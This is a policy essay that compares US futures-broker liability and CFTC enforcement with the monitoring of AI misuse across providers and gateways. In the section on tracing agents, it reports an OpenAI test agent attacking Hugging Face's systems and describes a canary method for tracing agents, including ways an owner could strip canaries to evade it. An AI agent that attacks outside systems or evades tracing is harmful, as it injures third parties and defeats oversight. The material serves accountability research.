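### Private text and the confidentiality objection

The futures rules work partly because trades are standardised. A December wheat contract on a given exchange is the same at every broker, so 200 contracts at one and 200 at another make 400. Misuse flags are harder to add up because AWS and OpenAI may use different classifiers, and two flags from one may be weaker evidence than a single flag from the other. The futures regulator also wants to know about large positions themselves, whereas a question about stored passwords is only a clue to what someone intends, and the person asking may have forgotten their own password.

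Prompts are also far more private than trades. A record of the farmer's wheat sales could help a rival trader, but the farmer's conversations with an AI model might reveal an illness, a divorce and a dispute with the bank. A business might send the model its source code or a client's legal papers. The Commodity Exchange Act restricts what the CFTC can publish about individual traders, whereas AI users mostly have to rely on private companies' promises.

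Business customers objected strongly when Anthropic started requiring 30-day retention. InfoQ explained that Bedrock had passed many companies' legal and security reviews because model providers never saw the data. Microsoft recognises that some customers may not have the right to let it store their prompts and have people read them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that regulated companies wanted their own staff to do any human review, because strict rules limit who can see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

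This is a serious objection to letting a provider's employees read everything, but a much weaker one to automated checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that try to keep the checks without having people read the content.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) announced Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the text in its own storage, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related requests and reports the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The customer can investigate using its own records and can share them with OpenAI to appeal.

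Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also keep the logs in the customer's cloud account and check them automatically. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This arrangement suits a bank whose users are its employees, since the bank has good reason to investigate someone who seems to be writing malware at work. It would be a bad arrangement for an application like Xanthorox, which sold help with malware, because its operators could have used the flags to learn which requests to disguise.

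Anthropic seems to recognise the difference. While it builds the new system, it offers eligible customers zero retention on Fable models for their own internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may extend zero retention to their business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic. OpenAI's design looks safer for an unvetted intermediary, because OpenAI receives a signal even if the intermediary ignores its own alerts.

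Both systems make it harder to compare customers. If each company's text is stored separately under its own key, software that checks one company at a time won't detect someone who splits an attack between two of them. The provider would have to compare the signals from each company, but a signal such as "moderate cyber risk" from both is much less informative than the prompts themselves, which might name the same target.

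A provider that monitors more strictly than its competitors may also lose customers. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its alternative about a week later. Anthropic then announced its own system, along with temporary zero retention for eligible customers. The new designs may catch misuse just as well, but customers can judge their privacy much more easily than anyone outside the companies can judge how well they detect misuse, so providers have a reason to compete on privacy even if detection suffers.

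### Tracing an agent to its owner

All these methods start with a request that looks suspicious to the company reading it. But sometimes the first sign of trouble is harm to an outsider, as when an AI agent is breaking into another company's servers.

Chocron and colleagues recount that in 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found and contained an automated attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. It became clear that OpenAI's test agent was the attacker only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to ask model providers whether the agent was theirs.

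Chocron and colleagues propose planting content, which they call a canary, for such an agent to read. If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, the canary can be very simple, such as an odd reference code in a customer-support message. The code then appears word for word in the log of whichever company runs the model. The paper reports nearly perfect detection in this easy case.

An owner who wants to hide could remove the code with software that rewrites everything before the model sees it. The researchers therefore plant meaning instead of exact words. On a website, this might be an unusual combination of subject, layout and style. The agent needs much of that information to do its job, so scrambling it will also make the agent work less well. The researchers report that this method withstood attempts at evasion.

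Tracing raises fewer privacy problems than general monitoring. An authorised body that requests a search, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, looks only for content it planted and doesn't need to read anyone else's prompts. The provider would have to reject requests without a legitimate basis. Otherwise, a government could plant canaries to find out who was reading a dissident's website with an AI agent.

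The method works only if the company running the model keeps logs, so zero data retention could defeat it entirely. If the logs are in the customer's own storage, searching them would require either software that can do so without the customer's cooperation or a request for that cooperation, which might warn the person under investigation. If the search leads only to a gateway's account, a safety identifier on the request would let the gateway find the app or user behind the agent. Without one, the gateway would need its own record of which app sent a request at that moment, and would then have to ask that app which user it came from.

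## Who pays for a broker's failure in futures law

Tracing misuse to a person doesn't pay for the damage. The student with the password stealer probably has very little money, and a thief using a stolen key may never come to court. Futures law deals with a similar problem when a salesperson cheats a customer and can't repay the loss. The customer can usually claim from the firm that employed the salesperson, and sometimes from the much larger broker that carried the account.

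### Liability for other people's misconduct

Suppose a salesperson at a small introducing broker tells the Kansas farmer that the firm's options programme has hardly ever lost money, when nearly every customer has lost money. An option is a right to buy or sell at a fixed price, and it can expire worthless. The farmer puts in $40,000 and loses it all.

The salesperson is liable for breaking the Commodity Exchange Act. To prove fraud, the farmer would normally have to show that the salesperson knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so an honest mistake is a defence. Other violations are easier to prove. For example, the eCFR's *Customer Protection Rules* require a broker to have a customer's authorisation before trading on their account, with no exception for a broker who meant well.

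Section 2(a)(1)(B) of the Act makes the salesperson's firm liable. In the wording on FindLaw, anything an agent or employee does "within the scope of his employment or office" counts as the firm's own act. The farmer doesn't have to show that the firm itself did anything wrong, and careful training would not be a defence. The firm could argue that the salesperson broke no rule, wasn't acting for the firm, or did something unrelated to the job.

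Firms also have a duty of their own, which does depend on fault. CFTC Rule 166.3 requires a registered firm to "diligently supervise" how its staff and agents handle customers' accounts and the rest of its futures business. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Cunningham Commodities, LLC*, a firm breaks this rule if its supervisory system is generally inadequate, or if it fails to apply a good system diligently. Ignoring customer complaints is evidence of a violation. A firm that followed sensible procedures has a defence, even if a salesperson still deceived someone. NFA Rule 2-9 puts a similar duty on the association's members.

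Section 13 of the Act covers people who help with a violation or control the violator. Anyone who "willfully" aids a violation is as responsible as the person who commits it, so a futures commission merchant (FCM) that carried the farmer's account and knew nothing of the fraud would not be liable for aiding it.

A person who controls a violator, such as the introducing broker's owner, can be liable to the same extent as the violator. But only the CFTC can bring that kind of case, so the farmer can't use this provision. The CFTC must prove that the owner either did not act in good faith or knowingly induced the violation.

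The CFTC can combine several of these rules in one case. In *JCC Inc v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, it charged an FCM as the principal of an introducing broker and charged three individuals with both aiding the violations and controlling the violators.

### Forty-five thousand dollars or a guarantor

An introducing broker is usually a separate company, so section 2(a)(1)(B) does not automatically make the FCM liable for the broker's salespeople. Before 1982, FCMs got some of their business through agents, most of them unregistered, and often denied responsibility for agents who broke the law. The CFTC wanted to register every agent as an associated person of an FCM. According to the D.C. Circuit's *First American Discount Corporation v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000), a Senate committee thought it wrong to turn independent businesses into branch offices or to make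 FCMs liable for them. Congress instead created a separate category, the introducing broker, and authorised the CFTC to set financial requirements so that these firms could meet their obligations.

In 1983 the CFTC proposed a minimum of $25,000 in capital for introducing brokers, with a warning level that would have raised the effective minimum to $37,500. The industry objected, and the CFTC settled on $20,000. It also adopted an alternative that several FCMs had suggested, which let a broker hold no capital of its own if an FCM guaranteed it.

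Introducing brokers still have this choice. The CFTC's *Minimum Adjusted Net Capital Requirements for Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers* puts the minimum for an independent broker at $45,000 of adjusted net capital, which is roughly a firm's liquid assets minus its debts, with deductions for assets that might fall in value. A broker needs more if the NFA sets a higher figure, or if the broker also deals in securities and securities rules require more.

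A futures commission merchant (FCM) needs at least $1 million in adjusted net capital. The full rule, republished by CustomsMobile, sets the minimum at 8 percent of the margin (the deposits that cover possible losses) on the positions it carries, if that is more. An FCM carrying positions that require $500 million in margin would therefore need at least $40 million. The CFTC's *Revised Adjusted Net Capital Requirements for Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers* (2009) set the basic minimums, raising the introducing broker's from $30,000 and the FCM's from $250,000.

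An introducing broker doesn't have to hold the $45,000 in minimum capital if it signs a guarantee agreement with a futures commission merchant (FCM). The FCM becomes jointly and severally liable for the broker's violations of futures law, so a wronged customer can collect the full amount owed from either firm. The CFTC prescribes the agreement's wording, so the two firms can't weaken it. The guarantee does not cover the broker's other debts, such as its rent.

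The FCM must also supervise a broker it guarantees. FindKnowDo's *NFA Notice 1-13-08* reports an NFA reminder that this includes the broker's advertising and other communications with the public. Kroll's *NFA Issues Updated Interpretive Notice Regarding the Supervision of Branch Offices* (2019) lists due diligence, written procedures and continuing training among the FCM's tasks from January 2020. In return, the broker must normally keep every customer's account with the FCM that guarantees it, although Katten's *CFTC Grants Relief to IB* describes an exception that let one firm pass some trades to other FCMs. This restriction also lets the guarantor see the trading it may have to pay for.

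A gateway could offer the homework app a similar arrangement. If it had to pay for the app's failures, it would have a good reason to look at the app's traffic, and it would probably turn away many apps that it now accepts.

### What one guarantee cost

Cunningham Commodities, a futures commission merchant (FCM) in Illinois, had plenty of warning about a bad introducing broker before guaranteeing it. In September 2018, the broker, which the CFTC calls "Entity A", moved nearly all its customers to Cunningham. Entity A sent every customer the same options recommendations, and customers accepted by replying "yes" to a text or email.

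Over the next few months, one customer told Cunningham's chief compliance officer that Entity A had defrauded him. Another had returned from military service overseas to find he had lost $17,000. While preparing tax forms in January 2019, the compliance officer learned that nearly all of Entity A's customers had lost money the previous year.

In March 2019, Entity A told Cunningham that it was short of capital and asked for a guarantee. It also forwarded a letter from the NFA, whose investigators had posed as customers, accusing Entity A of misleading people. Cunningham signed the guarantee anyway. At the compliance officer's suggestion, Entity A agreed to record its sales calls, but nobody at Cunningham listened to them while the guarantee lasted. Customers lost about $640,000 more before Cunningham dropped Entity A in December, after CFTC staff warned that Cunningham itself might face charges.

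The CFTC made Cunningham pay a $250,000 penalty for poor supervision. Separately, it held Cunningham strictly liable for anything Entity A had to repay for its conduct during the guarantee, up to $640,000. Cunningham would have owed this even if it had listened to every call. Cunningham admitted its liability under the guarantee and settled without admitting or denying the other findings.

The guarantee did not cover customers' losses from before March 2019. But the CFTC dated the supervision failure from September 2018, when Entity A was still an independent broker. An FCM therefore can't ignore signs of fraud in the accounts it carries just because it has not guaranteed the broker that introduced them.

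Cunningham could have refused to give the guarantee. The D.C. Circuit relied on this point when First American, another FCM, argued that the capital requirement was so high that it forced brokers into guarantees. The court called the guarantee voluntary because an FCM can use its own employees or deal only with brokers that have enough capital.

### How a guarantee ends

Under the CFTC rule on eCFR, either firm can end a guarantee with 30 days' written notice, or at any time if both agree or one has good cause. The broker must then stop doing business unless it has a new guarantor or shows that it has enough capital of its own. It can have only one guarantor at a time. An FCM may not give a guarantee while it is short of capital or facing certain CFTC proceedings.

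A futures commission merchant (FCM) that guarantees an introducing broker stays liable for what the broker did during the guarantee, but not for what the broker does after it ends. This limit mattered to Prestwick, a group of Canadian investment companies that put about $7 million into a trading pool in 2005 and 2006. The pool's introducing broker was Acuvest, which Peregrine, an FCM, had guaranteed since 2004. Peregrine ended that guarantee in August 2006 and gave a new one in July 2008. Prestwick complained of misconduct in July 2007, when neither guarantee was in force.

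Prestwick had recovered only about $3 million and wanted Peregrine to pay the rest. It argued that the first guarantee still protected accounts opened while it was in force. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *Prestwick Capital Management, Ltd. v. Peregrine Financial Group, Inc* (2013) because it would leave an FCM with no way out of a guarantee when circumstances changed.

That is fair to the FCM but hard on customers, who can lose their protection without doing anything. The rule requires the firms to notify the CFTC and the industry bodies that oversee them, but it doesn't require them to tell customers. Guarantee agreements are public, so the Kansas farmer could look up whether his broker still had a guarantor, but few farmers would think to keep checking.

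### Where the farmer can claim, and from whom

The farmer can sue in court, go to arbitration at the NFA or another body, or ask the CFTC for reparations, a procedure in which CFTC officials decide customers' claims against registered firms. A broker may ask him to agree to arbitration in advance but can't make that a condition of opening an account. Even if he agrees, he can still choose reparations within 45 days of hearing that the broker will demand arbitration. If they arbitrate, the broker must offer at least one organisation where most of the panel can be people with no ties to the exchange, and must normally pay any extra cost of such a panel.

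In a 1999 reparations case, the CFTC official explained that a customer claiming less than $30,000 had to use a shorter, summary procedure instead of a formal hearing. The farmer's $40,000 would have been enough for a formal hearing.

| Possible source of payment | If the introducing broker is guaranteed | If it is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | Liable for the fraud | The same |
| Introducing broker | Liable for its salesperson, with no need to show fault | The same |
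| FCM as guarantor | Liable, with no need to show fault | Not liable |
| FCM as principal | Probably liable if the agreement makes the broker its agent, as Cunningham's did | Liable only if the farmer proves that the broker was its agent |
| FCM as supervisor | Liable if it supervised the broker carelessly | May be liable if it ignored signs of fraud |
| FCM as aider | Liable only if it wilfully helped | The same |

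With a guaranteed broker, the farmer would claim against the salesperson, the broker and the FCM. If the salesperson has spent the money and the broker has none, the FCM pays the full $40,000. The FCM may have a contract that lets it recover this from the broker, but a broker that couldn't pay the farmer probably can't pay the FCM either.

First American had guaranteed Wolf Futures, an introducing broker that traded for a customer named Gregory Violette without his written authorisation. A CFTC official awarded Violette $13,438.50 plus interest and costs, and held First American liable as guarantor. First American argued that a clause in Violette's account agreement excused it, but the CFTC and the D.C. Circuit disagreed. Violette filed his complaint in December 1996 and the court decided the case in 2000, so a guarantor that appeals can make even a small customer wait years.

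With an independent broker, the farmer can be sure of much less. The broker's minimum required capital is $45,000, which would cover his loss if he were the only victim. If nine other customers had lost the same amount, the claims would total $400,000 and the required capital would cover about 11 cents of each dollar. The farmer would then want the FCM to pay. In reparations he could allege that the FCM broke the supervision rule, but he would have to show what it did wrong and probably that this caused his loss. Customers sometimes name everyone in the chain. In the CFTC's *Sommerfeld v. Aiello*, the complaints named individuals, a company called Dearborn Capital Management, and the FCM Refco.

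### When an independent firm counts as the FCM's agent

If the independent broker was really the FCM's agent, section 2(a)(1)(B) makes the FCM pay without proof of fault. The leading decision is the Eleventh Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Gibraltar Monetary Corp., Inc* (2009). Gibraltar, a Florida firm, sold currency options to the public and sent its customers only to Forex Capital Markets (FxCM), a registered FCM. Gibraltar did much the same job as an introducing broker, but was not legally one because it did not have to register.

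Of Gibraltar's 273 clients, 13 made money and most of the others lost everything they had invested. Its salespeople played down the risks and reassured customers by mentioning that FxCM was regulated. Some of Gibraltar's officers had worked at other firms that the CFTC had charged with fraud. FxCM said it didn't know this, because it had not investigated Gibraltar before doing business with it.

The court held that FxCM was not liable. An agency exists only if both firms consent to it and the FCM controls the other firm. FxCM's contracts repeatedly denied any agency, and FxCM had no part in Gibraltar's hiring, training or trading strategy. FxCM set criteria for customers and, after a complaint, asked Gibraltar to describe its advertising, but the court did not think this amounted to control. The trial court had ordered three of Gibraltar's people to pay more than $2.75 million to 253 customers.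 Because FxCM was not liable, those customers could collect only from the three or from Gibraltar itself.

The CFTC had argued for a broader test that considers all the circumstances, not just control. It had used that test in *Reed v. Sage Group* (1987) to find an agency relationship where the FCM supplied another firm with research and account documents, could inspect its books, and required it to report complaints. The Eleventh Circuit thought *Reed* used the wrong test, but other courts have disagreed about whether control is necessary. The Eleventh Circuit also asked only whether the trial judge's view of the facts was plausible, so another judge might have decided against FxCM on the same evidence.

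*CFTC v. Gibraltar Monetary Corp*, a comment in the Fordham Law Review, criticises the decision for letting FCMs avoid liability without looking into the character of the firms that bring them customers. This is a serious problem, since Reed's FCM became liable partly because it had the power to inspect and ask questions, while FxCM escaped liability partly because it had kept its distance. The supervision rule partly corrects this by allowing the CFTC to penalise an FCM that ignores complaints, but a penalty doesn't necessarily repay customers.

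The same test could discourage AI companies from monitoring. A gateway that reads an app's logs, sets its security rules and approves its advertising would look much more like a principal than one that just forwards requests. If liability depended on control, a gateway's lawyers might advise it to learn as little as possible about its apps. A guarantee avoids this because the guarantor must pay whether or not it monitored, and monitoring gives it a chance to prevent the loss.

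### People who are not customers

The guarantee protects people with accounts at the introducing broker. Futures firms also have duties to the market and the public, but it is much less clear that anyone outside the firm can collect money when a firm neglects those duties.

The supervision rule covers a firm's whole futures business, so the CFTC can use it to protect the market as well as customers. Zwirb's *FCM Penalized for Failure of Supervision with No Underlying Violation of Law* describes an FCM that let one account build up an options position it couldn't afford. The FCM had to take over the account and lost a substantial sum. The CFTC then fined it $1.5 million, without needing to show that anyone had cheated a customer. An FCM that loses too much on one account could endanger its other customers and the clearing house.

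Checks against money laundering mainly protect the public. If a swindler deposits stolen money in a futures account, the swindler is the FCM's customer, but the victims may not be. In a federal appeals case on FindLaw, the plaintiffs accused several FCMs of failing to ask where other people's trading money had come from. Only three of their nine claims were under the Commodity Exchange Act or the federal racketeering law. The other six, including negligence, relied on state law.

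A guarantee copied from futures law might repay the homework app's subscribers if the app cheated them, but it would pay nothing to the person whose passwords the student stole. To compensate victims like that person, an AI guarantee would have to cover people who have no account with any company in the chain.

Such a guarantee would also be much harder to price. Cunningham could see every account it had guaranteed, and it owed at most the $640,000 that customers lost in those accounts. A gateway can count the homework app's requests, but a single request might produce a program that steals anywhere from ten passwords to ten million.

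## What futures enforcement has punished and what it missed

Cunningham had to answer for a small broker's fraud because it had signed a guarantee. In most of the CFTC's cases against large futures firms, the firm is instead penalized for its own failure to watch an account, even when a smaller firm brought in the customer.

### A sugar trader with a borrowed login

In 2005 a floor broker who traded sugar futures for himself opened an account at FCStone, a futures commission merchant (FCM) in Missouri. He reported an annual income between $50,000 and $100,000 and a net worth under $25,000. The account came through Commodity Operations, a New York introducing broker that FCStone guaranteed.

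According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of FCStone, LLC, and Commodity Operations Inc*, FCStone's compliance manual applied to both firms and banned new trades by customers whose accounts were in deficit, as well as lending customers money for margin. On 17 December 2007 the trader began the day about $21,000 in deficit, traded 2,840 contracts and finished about $116,000 in deficit. The head of Commodity Operations then lent him the money to cover the deficit.

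The two firms took away the trader's login to the exchange's electronic system that month. He kept trading with another broker's login, and both firms knew it. On 19 February 2008 he bought and sold more than 30,000 contracts and ended the day with a position that required almost $3 million in margin. FCStone found out near the end of the trading day, when he told them.

Both firms needed to enforce the limits they had written down. A better identity check would not have helped, since they knew who the trader was and roughly how little money he had.

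The exchange, ICE Futures, fined FCStone $345,000 and the trader $200,000, and banned the trader permanently. The CFTC acted in March 2012, four years after the last trade, and ordered FCStone and Commodity Operations to pay $260,000 between them. It charged each firm with poor supervision under Rule 166.3 and did not use the guarantee. Commodity Operations had given up its registration two years earlier, but because the firms were jointly liable, the CFTC could collect the whole sum from FCStone.

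A much larger failure began in 2008 at FCStone, an FCM. According to CFTC (2013), the firm lacked adequate controls that year and for part of 2009 on customers' credit and on how large a position one customer could build. The CFTC fined it $1.5 million over one account's oversized options position. According to the Associated Press' *FCStone fined $1.5 million in CFTC settlement* (2013), two customers controlled the account, which lost $127 million. Much of that loss presumably fell on FCStone. Zwirb notes that, besides paying the fine, the firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

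The account's loss was about 85 times the fine. The risk of losing that much gave FCStone a far stronger reason to monitor the account than the threat of a penalty did, but it still failed to. This case suggests that having its own money at risk is a less reliable motive for a broker to monitor customers than one might expect.

### Interactive Brokers and the missing reports

Interactive Brokers is both a futures commission merchant and a securities broker, so several regulators oversee it. In August 2020 it agreed to pay three of them a total of $38 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering checks. Less than a third of that, $11.5 million, went to the CFTC, the futures regulator. The SEC received another $11.5 million, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body for securities brokers, received $15 million.

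The SEC's part of the case concerned trades in the shares of very small companies. Over one year, Interactive Brokers left more than 150 suspicious activity reports unfiled. The CFTC charged the firm with poor supervision of several futures accounts and inadequate procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious transactions, and made it give up $706,214 (CFTC, 2020). This was the CFTC's first charge under Regulation 42.2, which requires futures firms to comply with the main US law against money laundering.

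The charges concerned what Interactive Brokers did after accepting customers. A firm can have a valid passport on file for every customer and still break these rules if nobody acts on suspicious transactions. The regulators didn't have to prove that each unreported trade was a crime, because the duty is to report suspicion. Such a duty is much easier to enforce than one that applies only once somebody has established what the customer was doing.

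### Customers behind sub-accounts

Two cryptocurrency cases most closely resemble the problem of a gateway with thousands of unidentified users. Both involve prime brokers, firms that give large traders access to several exchanges. A prime broker can hold a main account at an exchange and open sub-accounts under it for its customers.

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, let at least two prime brokers open sub-accounts that skipped its identity checks, according to the CFTC. American customers could then trade directly on Binance, which it was not supposed to allow. Its own terms of use also prohibited the arrangement. The CFTC sued in March 2023, and Binance agreed to settle that November.

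The CFTC settlement required Binance to give up $1.35 billion in gains, pay a penalty of the same size, and stop sub-accounts from getting around its new checks. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had to pay $150 million. Samuel Lim, Binance's former chief compliance officer, agreed to pay $1.5 million for evading US law and helping the company break it (CFTC, *Binance Former Chief Compliance Officer, Samuel Lim, Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million*, 2023).

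The CFTC found that Zhao and other senior managers at Binance knew the American rules, concealed American customers and told some of them how to evade the company's controls. The charges also included running an illegal derivatives exchange and acting as an unregistered FCM. The $2.7 billion is therefore a poor guide to what a firm might pay if sub-accounts were its only failing.

The Falcon Labs case shows the same arrangement from the broker's side. The company, a prime broker organised in the Seychelles, sold a product called Edge that gave institutions direct access to cryptocurrency exchanges. It held accounts at the exchanges in its own name and created sub-accounts for its customers, some of them in the United States. According to Baker McKenzie's *CFTC's First Action Against Intermediary* (2024), Falcon Labs gave the exchanges no information that identified those customers.

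Falcon Labs also took money or other assets from customers to back their trades, which made it a futures commission merchant under the Commodity Exchange Act. CFTC (2024) charged it with failing to register as one. Falcon Labs gave up about $1.18 million in fees and paid a penalty of half that amount.

Falcon Labs was charged with failing to register, not with hiding customers' names from the exchange. Registered brokers with omnibus accounts may also withhold names, but they must themselves identify the customers. Falcon Labs withheld the names without taking on a registered broker's duties.

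The CFTC has also penalised the firm higher up such a chain. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Orders FCM to Pay $200,000 for Supervisory Violations (with Lofchie Comment)* describes an FCM that failed to stop a customer from using its own account to act as a broker for other people. The CFTC penalised the FCM for poor supervision, so it didn't need to show that the FCM had agreed to the arrangement. An AI company is in a similar position when an account that looks like an ordinary developer's turns out to be a reseller's.

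### Whose failure the CFTC punished

The cases involve firms at different points in the chain, but the charges are fairly consistent.

| Case | Firm charged | Main failing | Payment to the CFTC or customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCStone and Commodity Operations, 2012 | FCM and introducing broker | Poor supervision by each | $260,000 between them |
| FCStone, 2013 | FCM | Poor supervision | $1.5 million |
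| Interactive Brokers, 2020 | FCM | Poor supervision and reporting | $12.2 million |
| Binance, 2023 | Exchange | Illegal exchange, no registration, poor identity checks | $2.7 billion, plus sums from two executives |
| Falcon Labs, 2024 | Prime broker | No registration | About $1.8 million |
| Cunningham | FCM | Poor supervision, and a guaranteed broker's fraud | $250,000, plus up to $640,000 under the guarantee |

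Only the $640,000 in the Cunningham case was liability for another firm's wrong regardless of fault. In the other cases, the CFTC alleged that the firm it charged had broken a duty of its own. That duty was often to notice what someone else was doing, so a large firm can pay because of a small one's misconduct without being legally responsible for it. The CFTC then has to show that the large firm supervised badly, which takes more work than enforcing a guarantee.

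No firm in these cases avoided enforcement by citing another firm's checks. The CFTC charged FCStone even though Commodity Operations had agreed to supervise the accounts it introduced, and Binance could not leave identification to its prime brokers. But these cases are weak evidence about the formal reliance rule for identity checks, because FCStone's failure had nothing to do with identity and Binance was evading the American rules altogether. A broker that had obtained the right contract and yearly certificates would probably never appear in an enforcement order, so these orders can't show how often reliance protects firms.

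The delays are harder to excuse. The sugar trader overspent for about six months, and the CFTC then took four years to penalise the firms. The options case took about as long. If a regulator of AI gateways were equally slow, its order might concern models that nobody used any more. Misusers can switch models within a day, as MiniMax did, so the first response has to come from a firm that can cut off access immediately. Even cutting off access can fail, as it did when FCStone removed the trader's login but let him use someone else's.

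### The money that auditors thought was there

In the worst recent failures in American futures brokerage, two futures commission merchants (FCMs), MF Global and Peregrine Financial Group, took their own customers' money. An FCM has to keep customers' money separate from its own, and both firms reported that they were doing so. Neither case involved anonymous customers or rogue introducing brokers.

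MF Global, run by the former New Jersey governor Jon Corzine, had bet heavily on European government bonds and ran short of cash in October 2011. In its last days it used customers' money to meet its own obligations. It filed for bankruptcy on 31 October, and the trustee later estimated that about $1.6 billion of customers' money was missing. The exchange operator CME Group, MF Global's front-line auditor, had checked the firm's records of customer funds in that final week without finding a serious problem.

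Customers eventually got all their money back, though many waited more than two years. The CFTC sued Corzine in 2013, and he settled in 2017 by paying a $5 million penalty. The repayment and the penalty came too late to be much help to a farmer who needed his margin money in November 2011 to plant the next crop.

Peregrine collapsed in July 2012. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf Sr., had been stealing from customers for nearly twenty years, and over $200 million was missing. The NFA was Peregrine's front-line auditor and inspected it regularly. When auditors wrote to Peregrine's bank to confirm a balance, they used an address Wasendorf had supplied, a post office box he controlled. He forged the bank's replies as well as its statements. He could no longer hide the fraud once the NFA began to confirm balances with banks electronically. A court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

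Peregrine also guaranteed the introducing broker Acuvest, whose investors lost their case in the Seventh Circuit. Money was already missing from Peregrine when it gave the first guarantee in 2004. It was bankrupt by the time the court ruled in 2013, so even if the investors had won, they would have been claiming against a bankrupt firm. A guarantee is worth only what the guarantor can pay, and regulators were badly wrong about how much money Peregrine had.

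The two failures needed different remedies. MF Global misused customer money within days, between reliable checks, while Peregrine's fraud survived many checks because each relied on documents that Wasendorf handled. The NFA and CME responded by collecting balances daily and directly from the banks. In 2013 the CFTC adopted wider reforms, which among other things require an FCM's senior managers to approve large withdrawals of the firm's own money from customer accounts, because that money protects customers from a shortfall.

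The 2013 rules also required banks to give the CFTC read-only electronic access to the accounts. The CFTC has since dropped this requirement, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). The change may make little difference while the industry bodies get balances from the banks themselves, but it removes one way for the CFTC to check the accounts without relying on anyone else.

Peregrine's auditors made a mistake that an AI provider could easily repeat. Suppose a gateway has to tell OpenAI every month how many users it investigated and how many it banned. A dishonest gateway could invent both numbers. OpenAI could compare them with its own records, for instance to see whether supposedly banned safety identifiers were still sending requests. It could also pay someone to open an account at the gateway and misbehave. Either check would provide much stronger evidence than a log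 the gateway prepared for the auditor.

### Fewer cases and fewer staff

The CFTC has brought far fewer cases since 2024. Senator Durbin's office gives these figures for fiscal years, which end in September:

| Fiscal year | New enforcement actions | Money ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96 | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | 58 | $17.1 billion |
| 2025 | 13 | Less than $10 million |

Durbin is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but other sources support his criticism. NPR calculated from the CFTC's annual reports that the agency brought nearly 80 percent fewer actions in 2025 than its average over the previous decade (*As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks*, 2026). Banking Dive reports 11 actions for the year to January 2026. The CFTC normally publishes its results each November or December. It had not published those for 2025 by early 2026, according to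 Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, and a letter from Senator Reed's office asked it to release them. These totals exclude disciplinary cases brought by the NFA or the exchanges, such as ICE's fine against FCStone.

The dollar totals are even less informative than the number of cases. Of the $17.1 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion came from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Without FTX, the total would have been $4.4 billion, almost the same as the year before.

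The figure for 2025 also depends heavily on which cases and payments are counted. In January 2025, a court ordered defendants in an options fraud case, which the CFTC had filed in 2019, to pay more than $450 million. Durbin's "less than $10 million" must leave out older cases like this one. The CFTC's financial report shows that it collected $910.6 million in fines and forfeitures during fiscal 2025, about 90 times Durbin's figure. The total still owed to the CFTC fell by about the same amount, so most of the money collected was probably from earlier cases.

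The CFTC's workforce also shrank by 21.5 percent, from about 708 full-time equivalents at the end of fiscal 2024 to 556 a year later, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2026) lists 530 full-time employees. Durbin's letter cites reports that the enforcement office in Chicago, where much of the American futures industry is based, had no trial attorneys left.

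CFTC staffing showed signs of a partial recovery in 2026. NPR found a slight rise, and the agency expected to hire about 100 people by the end of the year. But it was still offering buyouts in June, according to a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). At Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, planned a review of the staff cuts, to begin in December.

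Staff losses can't explain the whole fall in cases, because staff fell by about a fifth and new cases by more than three-quarters. In a discussion published by FIA (2025), practising lawyers also pointed to a change in priorities and a reorganisation of the enforcement division. Caroline Pham, the acting chairman for most of 2025, wanted the division to concentrate on fraud and manipulation. By May 2025 it had disposed of several hundred matters, half of those it had open.

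This could be a sensible choice, since an agency with limited staff may do more good by pursuing one large fraud than ten firms with untidy records. But former enforcement lawyers told NPR that the agency also closed fraud cases. One of them, Joe Konizeski, said a foreign exchange fraud case was dismissed because the agency was short of staff. Konizeski was among those the agency forced out, so he may not be neutral, but he had worked there for 26 years.

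The new priorities matter particularly for supervision, which was the charge in most of the cases against FCMs. Under guidance from April 2025, when a firm reports its own supervisory failure, CFTC staff pass it to the enforcement division only if it is "material". A failure is material if it was especially serious or prolonged, if managers knowingly engaged in misconduct, or if the firm was unreasonably slow to fix it. The sugar trader's case might qualify, because both firms knew about the borrowed login. A firm that simply lacked a good procedure and quickly wrote one would probably deal only with the staff who supervise it. This spares honest firms an expensive investigation, but other firms may never hear about the failure.

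### Whether penalties change conduct

The number of cases depends on how many firms break the rules, what share of them the CFTC catches and which of those it charges, so the fall from 96 cases to 13 does not by itself show how much deterrence has changed. Suppose 200 firms break a rule and the CFTC penalises a tenth of them, which makes 20 cases. If heavier penalties then persuade half the firms to stop, and better surveillance doubles the share that the CFTC penalises, there are still 20 cases even though misconduct has halved.

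The SEC makes a similar point. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports that the agency brought 22 percent fewer actions in its latest fiscal year and called the count an incomplete measure of effectiveness. Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that earlier leaders had used resources to "run up numbers". The SEC has an obvious interest in saying this now, but it is right that a high count doesn't prove deterrence. By the same reasoning, the recent drop doesn't prove that firms are behaving well.

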